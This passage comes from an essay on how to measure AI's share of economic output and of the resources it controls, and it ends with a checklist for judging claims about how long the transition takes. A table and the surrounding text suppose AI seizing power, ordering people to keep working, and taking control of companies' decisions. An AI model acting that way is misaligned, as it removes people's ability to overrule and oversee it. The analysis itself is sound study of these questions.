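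Borrowed prices would be even less reliable for an automated economy, whose costs could be very different from its neighbours'. Suppose its AI makes a million robots that would sell for $50,000 each abroad but take $500 of resources each to make at home. People there produce $10 billion of other goods. AI's share of the economy is then 83% at foreign prices and 5% at domestic cost. Borrowed prices are acceptable if reasonable alternatives give similar results, but these two results differ so much that the observer should not report a single share.

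### Energy, computing and materials

Physical quantities can be measured without prices and can reveal changes that GDP misses, though they are poor substitutes for the AI share. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that energy use or chip production could grow explosively even if human tastes held back measured world output.

AI's share of energy use can fall while its share of work stays the same, because energy use depends on efficiency. Suppose AI does half of an economy's work and uses 30 of the economy's 100 units of energy. If better chips let it do the same work with 10 units, its share of energy use falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of 80).

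AI's share of all AI chips is always close to 100%, so its share of computing is meaningful only if the total includes human brains. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, using an estimate that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Those workers would make up roughly 3% of a workforce that also included 3.5 billion people. If a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which they also consider possible, the share is 0.3%.

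The tonnage of materials an AI handles depends mostly on the kind of work it does. An AI that runs a steelworks handles far more tonnes than one that designs medicines, even if the medicines are worth more.

Physical quantities are better for detecting rapid growth. If a closed automated zone's electricity use doubles every three months, its production is probably growing fast, whatever its goods would cost. Observers should therefore report energy and computing in their own units, without converting them into an AI share, and use them to decide where to look more closely.

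### Resources controlled by AI

Combining the AI share with the fraction of resources that AI controls, as Baumann does, is reasonable if whoever does the work also decides how to use the resources, as a self-employed carpenter does. The figures can be far apart when work and decisions are separate:

| Situation | AI share | Resources AI controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most work, but people decide on all major spending | 90% | 2% |
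| AI manages pension funds, and people do most of the work | 10% | 60% |
| AI has seized power and orders people to keep working | 0.1% | Almost 100% |

AI's share of work and its share of control over resources can also change at different times. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in 2045 but controls only 2% of resources, because people approve every large purchase. In 2046, companies stop requiring approval, and AI's share of control jumps to 70%. A simple average of the two shares rises from 41% to 75% in one year, although AI takes on no new work. Anyone who uses the average to time the transition will mistake this transfer of control for rapid automation.

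If prices disappear, a measure of control would capture something different from the AI share. AI does all the work in a fully automated economy whether an elected government or an AI runs it, but it controls almost nothing in the first case and everything in the second. Control matters more than the AI share for judging whether a point of no return has passed.

Control is hard to observe because it may not match legal ownership. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make more of companies' decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, while people may remain the owners on paper. Observers can test who has control by checking whether people have recently overruled the AI on a major decision and whether the resources then went where those people wanted. Without market prices, observers can still list the share of each physical resource that AI controls, such as 60% of power stations and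 20% of farmland, but they would need prices to combine these shares into one percentage.

### A checklist for a claimed transition duration

1. Does the duration refer to work that AI does or work that it could do?
2. Which systems count as AI, and which year's prices does the calculation use? Ask for the result at current prices and for the original work.
3. Is the duration in calendar years? If it is in economic time, check whether total output grew steadily.
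4. How much did AI output grow, and how much did human output shrink? If AI output hardly grew, the duration says little about AI's progress.
5. Did the share cross either threshold more than once? Ask for all the dates and the reason for each reversal.
6. Does the end point lie below any ceiling set by law or taste? If the author chose it after the share levelled off, ask what would happen if growth resumed.
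7. What fraction of output do people use, and how much of that does AI produce? A low and falling fraction may mean that AI systems are producing mainly for one another.
8. Where did the prices come from? If they are calculated or borrowed, ask for the result under at least one other method.
9. What resources does AI control? This should be a separate figure, with its own dates.
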